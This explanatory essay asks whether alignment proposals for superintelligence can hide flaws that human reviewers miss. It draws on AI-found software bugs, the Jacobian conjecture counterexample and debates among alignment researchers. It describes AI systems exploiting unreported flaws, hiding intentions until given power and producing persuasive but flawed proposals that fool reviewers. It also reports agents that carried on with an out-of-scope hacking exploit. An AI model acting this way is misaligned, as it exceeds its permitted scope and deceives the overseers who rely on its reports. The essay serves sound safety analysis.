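# Could an alignment proposal hide a flaw that humans miss and a superintelligence would find?

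## What a reviewer of an alignment proposal has to judge

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system act as its designers intend. Definitions vary, but *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives a common one that requires a system's goals, values and behaviour to be consistent with what its creators or operators intend. It adds that in practice researchers work on behaviour, because they still know little about what goals, if any, today's systems have. An alignment proposal is a plan for making a system act as intended, together with an argument that the plan will work.

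Such proposals matter most for superintelligence, meaning an AI system much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People can usually work out what an ordinary program did wrong and switch it off, but they might not be able to do either with a superintelligence. A reviewer (a person or a team) therefore has to judge the proposal before the system runs, despite being less capable than the system. A proposal could pass every human review and still contain a flaw that the system would find.

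### A small invented proposal

A company wants a superintelligence to design medicines. It asks a panel of doctors to read 100,000 drug plans and score each one, high if the drug would help patients and low if it would hurt them. It then trains a smaller program to predict the panel's scores, and trains the superintelligence to write plans that this program rates highly. The superintelligence can produce only text, and the doctors read every plan before a laboratory makes anything. The company says this setup cannot produce a harmful drug.

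That claim depends on several load-bearing assumptions, which are premises whose failure would make the proposal fail. The doctors must be able to recognise a harmful plan. The scoring program must agree with the doctors about plans unlike any of the 100,000. Training must leave the superintelligence aiming at good plans, rather than at something else that earned the same scores. And the plans must affect the world only through the drugs they describe, which is less obvious than it looks because a text can also persuade its reader. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) uses the field's usual names for two of these difficulties: outer alignment (giving the system the right objective) and inner alignment (whether the system adopts that objective).

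A flaw is a gap between what a proposal's designers say it guarantees and what it does guarantee, which could let the system act against their intent. The medicine proposal has one in its first premise. Doctors score what they can see in a plan, so a compound that destroys the liver after fifteen years, by a mechanism no doctor knows about, gets the same score as a harmless one. The company promised no harmful drugs, but its procedure only excludes those that this panel can recognize as harmful.

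That comparison only works if the company wrote its promise down first, because without a stated guarantee a reviewer has no standard to judge the proposal against. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that people can describe almost any bad outcome afterwards as "unintended", and argues for fixing the target in advance, much as negligence law judges an act by what was knowable at the time.

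### Three conditions for harm

A flaw in an alignment proposal causes harm only if reviewers miss it and the deployed system reaches it. The chance of harm is therefore the product of three probabilities: that the proposal has a flaw, that reviewers miss the flaw if there is one, and that the system reaches it if they do. Most disagreements about alignment proposals are about one of these factors, and it helps to know which one.

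A superintelligence can reach a flaw without malice, or even awareness. Suppose the scoring program rates one plan in a billion far too highly. A person picking plans at random would almost never find such a plan, but training pushes the superintelligence towards the highest scores available, and the overrated plans are among those with high scores. A weak system might search too little to find them, so the flaw can be harmless for years and then matter as soon as a stronger system is used.

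The other route is that the system recognises the flaw and exploits it. But a system can notice a flaw without exploiting it. If the superintelligence shares the company's aim of helping patients and works out that the doctors cannot see late liver damage, it has good reason to tell them, and the company would end up with a better proposal. Great skill at finding flaws is therefore alarming only in a system that would exploit them, or that would carry on without reporting them.

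There is a logical reason why a reviewer can't rely on this very much.

If the flaw is in the premise about the system's aims, a system with the wrong aims would have to report it. Existing systems also don't reliably report the problems they notice. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. The AI agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack but continued. One wrote that the "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", but went on because the task was otherwise impossible and its peers were doing the same, and an agent could reason this way without being hostile to humans.

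### Closing every gap and finding one

The designer of a proposal must close every gap, while a searcher needs to find only one. A searcher here is anyone or anything that looks for flaws or reaches them by optimising, such as an expert, a program or the deployed system itself. The security expert Bruce Schneier (1997) described the same asymmetry in computer security in *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks*. Attackers also ignore the designer's assumptions about where an attack will come. Schneier mentions art thieves who got past good locks by cutting through the walls of houses with a chainsaw, and the web browser Netscape, whose security failed despite good ciphers because of a bug in its random-number generator.

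The more steps an argument depends on, the more reliable the designer has to make each one. If an argument depends on 50 steps, each independently 99% likely to be sound, the chance that all 50 are sound is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. Roughly four in ten such arguments therefore contain a flawed step, even though a reviewer would be right to feel confident about any single step. At 95% per step, the whole argument is sound only about 8% of the time. For the whole argument to be 99% reliable, each step would have to be about 99.98% reliable, which allows about one failure in 5,000.

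These figures are illustrative and depend heavily on the assumption that the steps fail independently. Steps that rest on a common assumption tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, where all 50 are always right or wrong together, the whole argument is as reliable as one step, at 99%. A shared assumption may therefore make a flaw less likely to exist. But it may also make a flaw much more likely to get past review, because reviewers often hold the same assumptions as designers. The two groups then make correlated errors, which are mistakes that tend to occur together because they share a cause.

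Schneier's *Security in the Real World* contrasts safety engineering, which deals with random faults, with security engineering, which deals with an adversary who makes exactly the wrong thing fail at exactly the wrong time. The analogy with security is imperfect because an optimising AI system may have no wish to break anything, but such a system is not a source of random faults either. So "this would hardly ever happen by chance" is a weak reason for the reviewer of the medicine proposal to ignore a gap.

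### Where the worry comes from

Schneier also made the remark that people most often cite on this subject, that anyone, from an amateur to the best cryptographer, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break". Wiktionary's *Schneier's law* dates the remark to 1998 and its name to a 2004 speech by the writer Cory Doctorow. The idea is much older. In *Schneier's Law*, Schneier quotes Charles Babbage complaining in 1864 that everyone with a moderate knowledge of deciphering believes he can construct a cipher nobody else can read.

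Schneier warns against treating people's failure to break their own system as evidence that it is secure. His remedy is years of analysis by the best cryptographers available, and he asks what those who vouch for a system have broken themselves. This works tolerably well for ciphers, because the likely attackers are people too. But if every expert alive attacked an alignment proposal and failed, that would show only that humans cannot break it. A superintelligence might still find a flaw, because the capability gap (the difference in ability between those who check a system and the system they check) would remain. AI systems have already found flaws in work that experts had checked. Schneier's remark does not imply that every design is breakable, however. He wrote in 1997 that cryptographers already had the algorithms and protocols they needed, and that most failures had other causes.

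Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in his essay "AGI Ruin" (first posted in June 2022 and later revised) that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try". He means the first time they operate a system so intelligent that it would kill everyone if it were misaligned. Developers can learn a great deal beforehand from weaker systems, but they could not learn from a sufficiently bad mistake with this one because they would be dead. He also writes that a powerful AI "searches parts of the option space we don't", so humans cannot foresee everything it might do.

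Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful system with a less than fifty percent chance of killing over a billion people, so he is not asking for a proof of safety or for perfect alignment. He also expects that people would solve the problem given a hundred years and unlimited retries. His argument depends on not having those retries. With retries, a flaw that reviewers miss causes an accident and people then fix it, which is how most engineering has always worked.

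Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares restate the claim in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers have to align an AI before it is capable of killing them, and that the alignment has to hold once it is capable. They compare this to testing a co-worker, Bob, as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of a country. The townspeople can still throw Bob out, so his good behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

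The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes the comparison in the discussion under *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*. He says there will be many Bobs, who will do the work of an intern, then of a junior employee, then of a manager, with real consequences at each stage. He finds it very unlikely that all of them would hide their intentions perfectly until the last stage. If things end badly, he expects that people will have had many chances to prevent it and failed each time. Another commenter replied that developers can improve their monitoring after each failure and still not know whether it works on a system that is able to take over, because they can test that only once. Both points can be right, since many flaws might appear early while others stay hidden until the end. A proposal's safety depends less on the reviewer if more of its possible flaws would appear in weaker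 systems.

*Fake alignment solutions*, a question on the forum LessWrong, describes a proposed solution that the field's best-known thinkers have studied for a very long time without finding a flaw. A weak AI trained with it behaves very well. The questioner would still hesitate to use it on a superintelligence, suspecting that for every true solution there are dozens of fake ones with flaws too subtle for the brightest humans to find. By analogy, a society that knows only basic arithmetic could understand the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, but still be no closer to proving or disproving it.

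If two dozen fakes passed review for every true solution, an approved proposal would have a 4% chance of being sound. But nobody has measured that ratio, and one respondent asked how anyone could estimate the number of flaws that no human can notice. The same respondent noted that the questioner had imagined a "really complicated" solution, which favours the conclusion because people overlook more mistakes in complicated things. The alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that a superintelligence could certainly find a plan that fools him, but he was unsure whether such a plan would turn up early in a search by people who were not trying to fool him. Checking a plan may also be easier than inventing it, which would help the reviewer.

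Wentworth thought that "can't see how it fails" is too low a bar in any case. He asked for a positive argument that the proposal works. He also wanted the design to tolerate errors, so he asked for a second argument that failure would probably be recoverable if the first argument had missed something crucial.

### Not every bug is a catastrophe

Soares has expressed a milder view of flaws. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, summarised MIRI's case in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. His summary included the premise that even minor mistakes in an advanced AI's design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment. Soares replied with the narrower claim that many mistakes that seem small early in the design process make the resulting system extremely difficult to align. He compared them to the early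 1970s decision by the designers of the C programming language to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. Decades later that decision was still a major source of security holes.

Soares expected any large program to contain plenty of trivial flaws. He thought even a serious flaw would most likely stop the system from working, and that another likely result was misalignment so obvious that the developers would see they must not deploy it. He did not conclude that the code must be free of bugs, or proven safe, before it is worth running.

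Soares expects most serious flaws to fail the second of the three conditions because people will notice them. That seems right for a first draft. It is less reassuring for a proposal that has been tested and repaired many times, because developers fix the flaws they notice, and those that remain are disproportionately hard to spot. Reviewers usually see a proposal at that later stage.

Researchers differ widely in how worried they are. Yudkowsky and Soares are among the most worried, and *IABIED Book Review* quotes their thesis that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models pretty well aligned, but titled his essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. His colleague Jan Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable, but that we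 don't yet know how to align systems whose actions humans cannot understand. Barak takes a middle position in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), arguing that models are becoming more aligned, but not quickly enough for the rising stakes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough, and that David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

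## What AI has found in work that experts had checked

The worry about missed flaws assumes that a more capable searcher finds things that careful experts overlook. Two cases from 2026 test that assumption. AI models found a bug in an operating system and a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture. People had examined the operating system's code and the conjecture for decades, and anyone with some patience can check what the models found.

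### A 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview. It gave the model only to selected organisations at first because the model was so good at hacking. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe using it to look for bugs in widely used software. The oldest bug they report was 27 years old and was in OpenBSD, a free operating system with a strong reputation for security. It let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, one of the basic protocols of the internet.

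Under TCP, the sender numbers its data, and the receiver acknowledges what has arrived. An extension called selective acknowledgement, which OpenBSD added in 1998, lets the receiver report separate ranges, such as bytes 1–10 and 15–20. The sender keeps a list of the "holes" between them, here bytes 11–14. When a new acknowledgement arrives, the code goes through this list, deleting any hole that the acknowledged range covers fully and shrinking any that it covers partly. If the range reveals another gap further on, the code adds a hole to the end of the list.

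OpenBSD's code checked that the end of the acknowledged range was plausible but never checked the start. This was usually harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.

The code that adds a hole had a second mistake. If a single acknowledgement deleted the only hole on the list and also called for a new one, the code tried to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer existed, and the machine crashed. This seemed impossible, because the range had to start at or before the hole's first byte to delete the hole, but after the highest byte acknowledged so far to add a new one. That highest byte lies beyond the hole, so no ordinary number meets both conditions.

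TCP's byte numbers have 32 bits, so they run up to about 4.3 billion and then start again from zero. To decide which of two numbers came first, OpenBSD subtracted one from the other and checked the sign of the result. This works as long as the two are less than half that range apart, which genuine ones always are.

A clock with only 16 numbers, 0 to 15, shows what goes wrong. On this clock, the subtraction treats one number as earlier than another if you can get from the first to the second by moving forward at most eight places. Suppose the hole starts at 3, the highest acknowledged byte is 6, and an attacker sends a range that starts at 12. Moving forward seven places from 12 leads to 3, so 12 counts as earlier than 3. Moving forward six places from 6 leads to 12, so 12 also counts as later than 6. Both conditions hold, so the code deletes the hole and tries to add another, and the machine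 crashes. The attacker could use such a distant number only because the code doesn't check the start of the range.

A reviewer who noticed only the missing check could reasonably have argued that it changed nothing, and one who noticed only the unsafe write could have argued that the program never reached it. An argument for an alignment proposal can also fail because of how its steps combine. The usual calculation of its reliability leaves this out because it covers only whether each step is sound by itself. An argument with 50 steps has 1,225 pairs of steps and 19,600 triples, and very few reviewers will go through those.

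Carlini and colleagues used a simple method. They put the program and its source code in a container with no internet access, asked the model to find a security vulnerability, and let it read the code, run the program and test its guesses. They gave each run a different file to concentrate on, so that hundreds of runs would not all find the same bug. A final run then judged whether each report was real and interesting. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this bug cost under $50, but the fair figure is the cost of the whole search, because nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

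An attacker could use the bug to crash a machine repeatedly but not to take it over. OpenBSD (2026) issued a patch on 25 March, with a notice that invalid acknowledgements of this kind "could crash the kernel", the core of the operating system. According to heise online's *OpenBSD 7.9*, the patch took three lines of code, and the developers classed it as a reliability fix.

### Where years of automated testing had failed

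Nearly every major video service relies on FFmpeg, a library for processing video. Researchers have tested it heavily by fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of randomly generated files and watching for crashes. Mythos Preview still found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg's code for H.264, a common video format.

A frame of H.264 video consists of one or more slices. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to, and it marks blocks that don't belong to a slice yet with the number 65,535. FFmpeg didn't limit the number of slices, so an attacker could build a frame with 65,536 of them, numbered from zero, and the last slice would have the same number as the marker. While decoding that slice, FFmpeg would treat a nonexistent block as part of it, write outside its memory and crash.

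Real video uses a handful of slices per frame, so random variations on it would hardly ever produce a frame with 65,536. Someone reading the code can notice that each table entry holds only 16 bits while the counter holds 32. Carlini and colleagues say that everyone who reviewed the code also missed this. They think an attacker would struggle to do more with the bug than cause a crash.

The marker dates from 2003, but it was harmless until developers reorganised the code in 2010, so a reviewer who approved it in 2009 would have been right. Approval of an alignment proposal could go out of date in the same way if the company later changed another part of the system.

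A third find, by Mythos Preview, was a memory error in a virtual machine monitor, a program that cloud providers use to keep their customers' software apart. Its developers had used a memory-safe language, which prevents such errors but allows exceptions, because code that deals with hardware has to handle raw memory addresses. The error was in one of these exceptions. The model could not turn it into a working attack.

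### Thousands of reports, and people to check them

The model reported many more bugs than these three, which alone could have been lucky finds. Anthropic hired professional security contractors to check its reports by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the first 198 reports, and were within one level of it in 98%.

Larger samples came from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave the model to about 50 partner organisations to repair their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reports a joint total of more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities after a month. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had by then assessed 1,752 of the bugs that the model rated high or critical in those projects. They confirmed 90.6% as real,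 but only 62.4% as high or critical. The model's severity ratings therefore look much less accurate here than in the first 198 reports, while its identification of bugs remains accurate.

Anthropic (2026) has since kept a public dashboard of the open-source work, which also covers other Claude models. On 2 November it showed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the software's maintainers (some without an outside check), and as far as it knew they had fixed 629, about one in eight. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down because they could not write fixes fast enough. A reviewer who used a strong AI searcher on an alignment proposal could likewise get more alleged flaws than anybody has time to examine.

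These are Anthropic's figures about its own product. In June, Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy about the data", since developers had patched almost none of the bugs and Anthropic would not release details. That complaint is now somewhat weaker, because Anthropic publishes the details of a bug once its disclosure period is over, and the dashboard names dozens of bugs in programs such as Wireshark, LibreOffice and the Linux kernel.

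### Better ability or more effort?

Schneier also disputed the claim that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models do, calling it "just not true". The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives different answers for finding a weakness and for exploiting it, that is, working out the inputs that make the weakness do damage.

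Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at exploiting flaws. Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index and put it about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. The difference was starker when Carlini and colleagues gave two models the same set of already repaired flaws in the Firefox browser. The older Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for this, and the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

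Whether a system can exploit a flaw in an alignment proposal bears on the last of the three conditions for harm, that the deployed system reaches the flaw. A company might test its proposal on one model, see that the model does not exploit a known weakness, and leave the weakness in place. The Firefox result suggests that such a test would be poor evidence of what the next model would do.

Epoch was much less sure about the model's ability to find vulnerabilities. In its count, the number of high and critical vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This increase could reflect more searching as well as greater ability, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and many more people were searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same bugs if somebody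 had paid for the search.

The security company AISLE tried something similar, and its *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that a small open model recovered the core of the OpenBSD bug. But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that AISLE's models had a lot of help, such as being told which part of the code to look at and what class of bug to look for. Even with help, the results were uneven. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that one model, Qwen3 32B, described the faulty OpenBSD code as "robust to such scenarios". In a separate test by the company Vidoc, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the bug in all three attempts and GPT-5.4 never did.

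I would expect most of the difficulty to lie in getting to the right few lines.

 A suspicious reader who already has the right page of code faces a far smaller task than one who has a whole operating system.

If cheaper models could have found these bugs, human review would look worse, because the experts missed flaws that did not take exceptional ability to find. The case that superior intelligence made the difference would also be weaker. An AI model can read every file equally closely a thousand times, which hardly any human team does.

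The data-transfer library curl provides similar evidence. It is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview arrived. Mythos Preview found one real vulnerability, of low severity, and raised four false alarms, which suggests that the earlier audits and scans had left little to find.

### The Jacobian conjecture

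The experts in the second case were mathematicians. A polynomial map takes one point to another, computing each new coordinate from the old ones by adding and multiplying. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near a point. Where the determinant is not zero, two different points that are close enough together never land on the same spot.

The Jacobian conjecture, which the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, states that any polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can be undone by another polynomial map. Such a map would therefore never send two different points to the same point, however far apart they were.

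The conjecture goes from a property that holds near every point to one that holds across the whole space. That step fails for maps in general. A spiral ramp in a car park has no folds, but a point on the second floor lies directly above a point on the first, so projecting the ramp onto the ground merges them. In effect, the conjecture was that polynomials are too rigid to behave like this.

Many people tried to prove it. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* mentions claimed proofs by Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, two famous mathematicians, in which others later found subtle errors. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three dimensions that he credited to the model Claude Fable 5. With u = 1 + xy, it sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

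F₁ = u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A reader can check by hand that three points have the same image. At (0, 0, −1/4), u is 1 and every term containing x or y vanishes, so the image is (−1/4, 0, 0).

At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so u and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The three coordinates are then:

F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

F₂ = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

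The third point is (−1, 3/2, 13/2), which differs from the second only in the signs of x and y. Changing both signs leaves F₁ unchanged and reverses the signs of F₂ and F₃. Both F₂ and F₃ are zero at the second point, so the image is again (−1/4, 0, 0). The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send this one point back to three different points.

The determinant is −2 everywhere. This is quick to confirm at the origin, where the matrix of derivatives has rows (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0). Confirming it elsewhere takes more algebra, which a computer can do at once. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the whole result with the proof checker Isabelle in an entry dated 20 July. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with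 a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, that somebody had already checked it in Lean, another proof checker, by the time he woke the next morning. Proof checkers have had flaws, but a sceptic can also do the algebra here on paper.

### Why nobody had stumbled on it

Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, counts equations to show how unlikely such a map looks. The map's highest-degree term, x³y³z, has degree seven (the sum of its exponents). Taking a derivative lowers the degree by one, and each term of the determinant is a product of three derivatives, so the determinant could have degree up to 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients. The determinant must be constant, so all the coefficients except the constant term must be zero, which gives 1,329 equations (Tao's post has 1,299, apparently a slip). A general map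 of degree seven has only 360 coefficients, 120 in each coordinate, with which to satisfy them.

A system with so many more equations than unknowns normally has no solution. Trial and error would not get far either, because even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3³⁶⁰ maps to try, or about 10¹⁷². That search would also miss Alpöge's map, which has coefficients as large as 12. The map is still a short formula, since only 16 of its 360 coefficients differ from zero.

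Tao's post also explains most of the apparent miracle. The product of a linear expression L and a quadratic expression Q is a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could have been L, so three different pairs give the same cubic. But if L and Q have no root in common, someone who knows the cubic and roughly which root came from L can recover the pair once its scale is fixed. So two nearby pairs never give the same cubic, although distant pairs can. The remaining step is to restrict the pairs to a slice that matches ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why this works.

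Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know whether a person could have found the map without AI. His 2026 paper, *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, uses the fact that no coordinate of an invertible polynomial map can be a product of simpler polynomials. Alpöge's F₃ factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). A person can therefore choose a third coordinate that factors, and then look for two others that make the determinant constant.

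Van den Essen chose x + x²y + x³z as one coordinate and assumed that the other two contain z only to the first power. The determinant then has a part with z², a part with z and a part without z. He set the first two parts to zero and the last to a constant, taking the simplest option whenever he had a choice. He then solved for the few remaining numbers, and the result was essentially Alpöge's map.

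He had already seen the answer and chose the third coordinate by looking at it. But every step is elementary, so humans could have found the counterexample. His account also suggests why nobody did. The natural place to start was x + x²y, a simple polynomial familiar to specialists, but he at first assumed, wrongly, that building a three-dimensional counterexample on it was "too much to hope for".

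Once people knew the conjecture was false, more counterexamples came quickly. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) credits a mathematician named Gallagher with an infinite family that came a day after Alpöge's post, and constructs others in higher dimensions. The two-dimensional case is still open.

Outsiders know much less about how Fable 5 found the counterexample. Anthropic says in a footnote to a later announcement that an encouraging prompt helped, but it gives no count of failed attempts like the thousand runs on OpenBSD. The case therefore shows that the model could find the counterexample, but not how reliably it finds such things.

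### How hard had the experts looked?

The search for a counterexample was less thorough than "open since 1939" suggests. Much of the work went into trying to prove the conjecture, or into the two-dimensional case, where computer calculations had ruled out counterexamples up to degree 100. Some specialists had suspected for decades that the conjecture failed in higher dimensions, and nobody had certified it as true in the way a reviewer certifies a proposal.

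Buzzard reports a similar argument in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026). A few days before Alpöge's post, AI had settled a 60-year-old question of the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck with another counterexample. A colleague told Buzzard that the counterexample was so easy to find that people couldn't have spent enough time on the problem. Buzzard, who had once spent a week on it, thought the colleague was in denial. An online discussion of his post quotes a mathematician who had spent many weeks on a third refuted conjecture, about flows in networks, and believed that almost all the experts in the field had thought about it too.

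So lack of attention probably explains only part of the record. Either way, the record offers a reviewer little reassurance, because an alignment proposal might get only a few months of study from a few dozen people. If people missed a formula with 16 terms over decades of occasional attention, then a few dozen reviewers finding no flaws is weak evidence that there are none. The evidence would be stronger if searchers as good as the next one had already examined the proposal, as they had with curl. How much stronger depends partly on what the flaws already found imply, statistically, about the rest.

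### Alignment proposals have no crash test

Code and mathematics both have clear tests of failure, such as whether a program crashes or whether three points have the same image. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a standard tool can confirm that such an error is real. They had earlier sent the makers of Firefox 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, and all of them were genuine. A record built this way mostly contains flaws that are easy to confirm, so we can't use it to judge how well AI finds flaws that are hard to confirm.

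The bugs were also of familiar types. Epoch AI reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers but said it had not found entirely new classes of vulnerability. People could follow every flaw described here once somebody pointed it out. A superintelligence might find flaws that humans cannot follow even then, but the record so far contains no examples of these. A searcher also doesn't have to be more capable overall to find a flaw, since weaker players have beaten superhuman Go programs.

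Suppose an AI critic of the hypothetical medical proposal warns that a certain family of drugs will cause the late liver damage that the doctors cannot see. The doctors cannot check the warning by running the plan and watching for a crash, as they could with software. They could look for the mechanism, which might take years of laboratory work, or decide whether to trust the critic, though a false alarm would look much the same to them.

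## Is checking a proposal easier than inventing one?

The company in the medicine example assumes that its doctors can judge drug plans they could never have written. Anyone who reviews a proposal for a superintelligence makes a similar assumption, and researchers disagree about how likely it is to be true. How much we should trust a reviewer's approval depends on whether it is.

Suppose half the proposals that reach a panel are sound, and the panel approves 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the flawed ones. An approved proposal is then 90% likely to be sound. If the panel instead approves 80% of the flawed ones, that probability falls to about 53%, only slightly above the original 50%. If only one proposal in a hundred is sound to begin with, a proposal approved by the more accurate panel is still only about 8% likely to be sound.

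### Leike's case for evaluation

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) argues that evaluating work is easier than producing it in most fields, probably including alignment research. Leike, who was then at OpenAI, wanted to build an AI that does alignment research better than people can and have people evaluate its work, instead of having people align a superintelligence directly. That plan saves effort only if evaluating the research is easier than doing it.

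Many of his examples are everyday. A football crowd can tell who is winning without being able to play, and a buyer can compare two smartphones without being able to build either. His research example is NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that had separate committees review the same papers. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet the committees agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions.

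That number is less impressive than it looks. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, which is close to the conference's usual rate, two committees deciding at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement is also a poor measure of correctness, because two committees can overlook the same mistake.

Leike himself lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether a string of bits is an encrypted picture of a dog. He also mentions food supplements, which often lack the benefits or the amount of active ingredient that their makers claim. Buyers have no laboratory, so they can only take the supplement and see how they feel. The doctors are in much the same position with late liver damage.

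Leike's claim comes in two versions. In the strong version, people without help can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. (Rejecting good ones matters less, because an AI can write more.) Leike thinks this is probably false. In the weak version, people with AI assistants are better at evaluating proposals than at writing them. He is more hopeful about this version, because an assistant can point out flaws that people would miss.

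Leike reported mixed results in January 2026. *Alignment is not solved* describes little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", difficult jobs without a clear right answer, although his team's work on supervising stronger models focused on them for much of 2025. Leike counts automated alignment research among these tasks. He still expects people to be able to follow the work of a human-level AI researcher, because alignment research is their own field. That seems reasonable for a human-level system, but it is less reassuring when a proposal's author is far more capable than its reviewers.

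### Persuasive proposals that are wrong

If developers train an AI to write proposals that reviewers approve, they also reward proposals that fool the reviewers. A critic raised this objection in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier essay by Leike.

Some critics also use a counting argument to support the suspicion that fake solutions far outnumber true ones. Being sound is a demanding condition on top of being persuasive, so they expect few persuasive proposals to be sound. If they are right, an AI that picked at random among persuasive proposals would almost always pick a flawed one, and asking it for a more persuasive one wouldn't necessarily help.

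But nobody writes proposals by picking at random. Honest researchers produce sound work far more often than the count would predict, because they are trying to be right. The count matters to the extent that an author selects only for persuasiveness, and an AI trained only on reviewers' approval comes uncomfortably close to doing that. Such an AI need not be hostile. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* starts with evaluation problems that arise when the AI is not working against people.

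Longer reviews should help, since other experts with a month to look for flaws may catch a fake proposal that passes an hour's reading. It is unclear how much they help when the author is much more capable than the reviewers.

Leike replies that if alignment proposals are no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who found a good one could not convince anybody else to use it, so human research would be in trouble too. But it seems at least as likely that people would be convinced by a bad proposal, because they accept informal arguments too readily. Even in mathematics, experts accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the gap.

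### Christiano and Wentworth

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, makes a stronger claim than Leike. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", he writes that in research and development verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He thinks people could probably check an AI's contributions to alignment research, which Yudkowsky denies. But he agrees with Yudkowsky that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so practical failures won't force them to solve it in time. He therefore expects alignment to depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning.

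John Wentworth thinks Christiano is badly wrong about this. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he predicts that if he researched almost any object in his house, such as the refrigerator, he would find defects he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. He missed them because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturer had little reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to get bad work whose flaws they miss in the same way, although he does not rule out success.

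Wentworth's refrigerator example shows that checking is hard, but not that it is harder than inventing. He would presumably end up with a much worse refrigerator if he had to design one himself. Christiano claims that checking is easier than inventing, which can be true even if both are hard.

Even if checking a proposal is easier than writing one, it may still be too hard for a reviewer to tell whether the proposal is safe. Wentworth's argument requires only one property of a system to be hard to check, if people's survival depends on it. His candidates include whether the system is deceiving its developers and whether its notion of "human" extends to new situations as ours does. Christiano's everyday evidence is a good reason to delegate a lot of research to AI, but a weaker reason to trust the final approval, where one missed flaw could be catastrophic.

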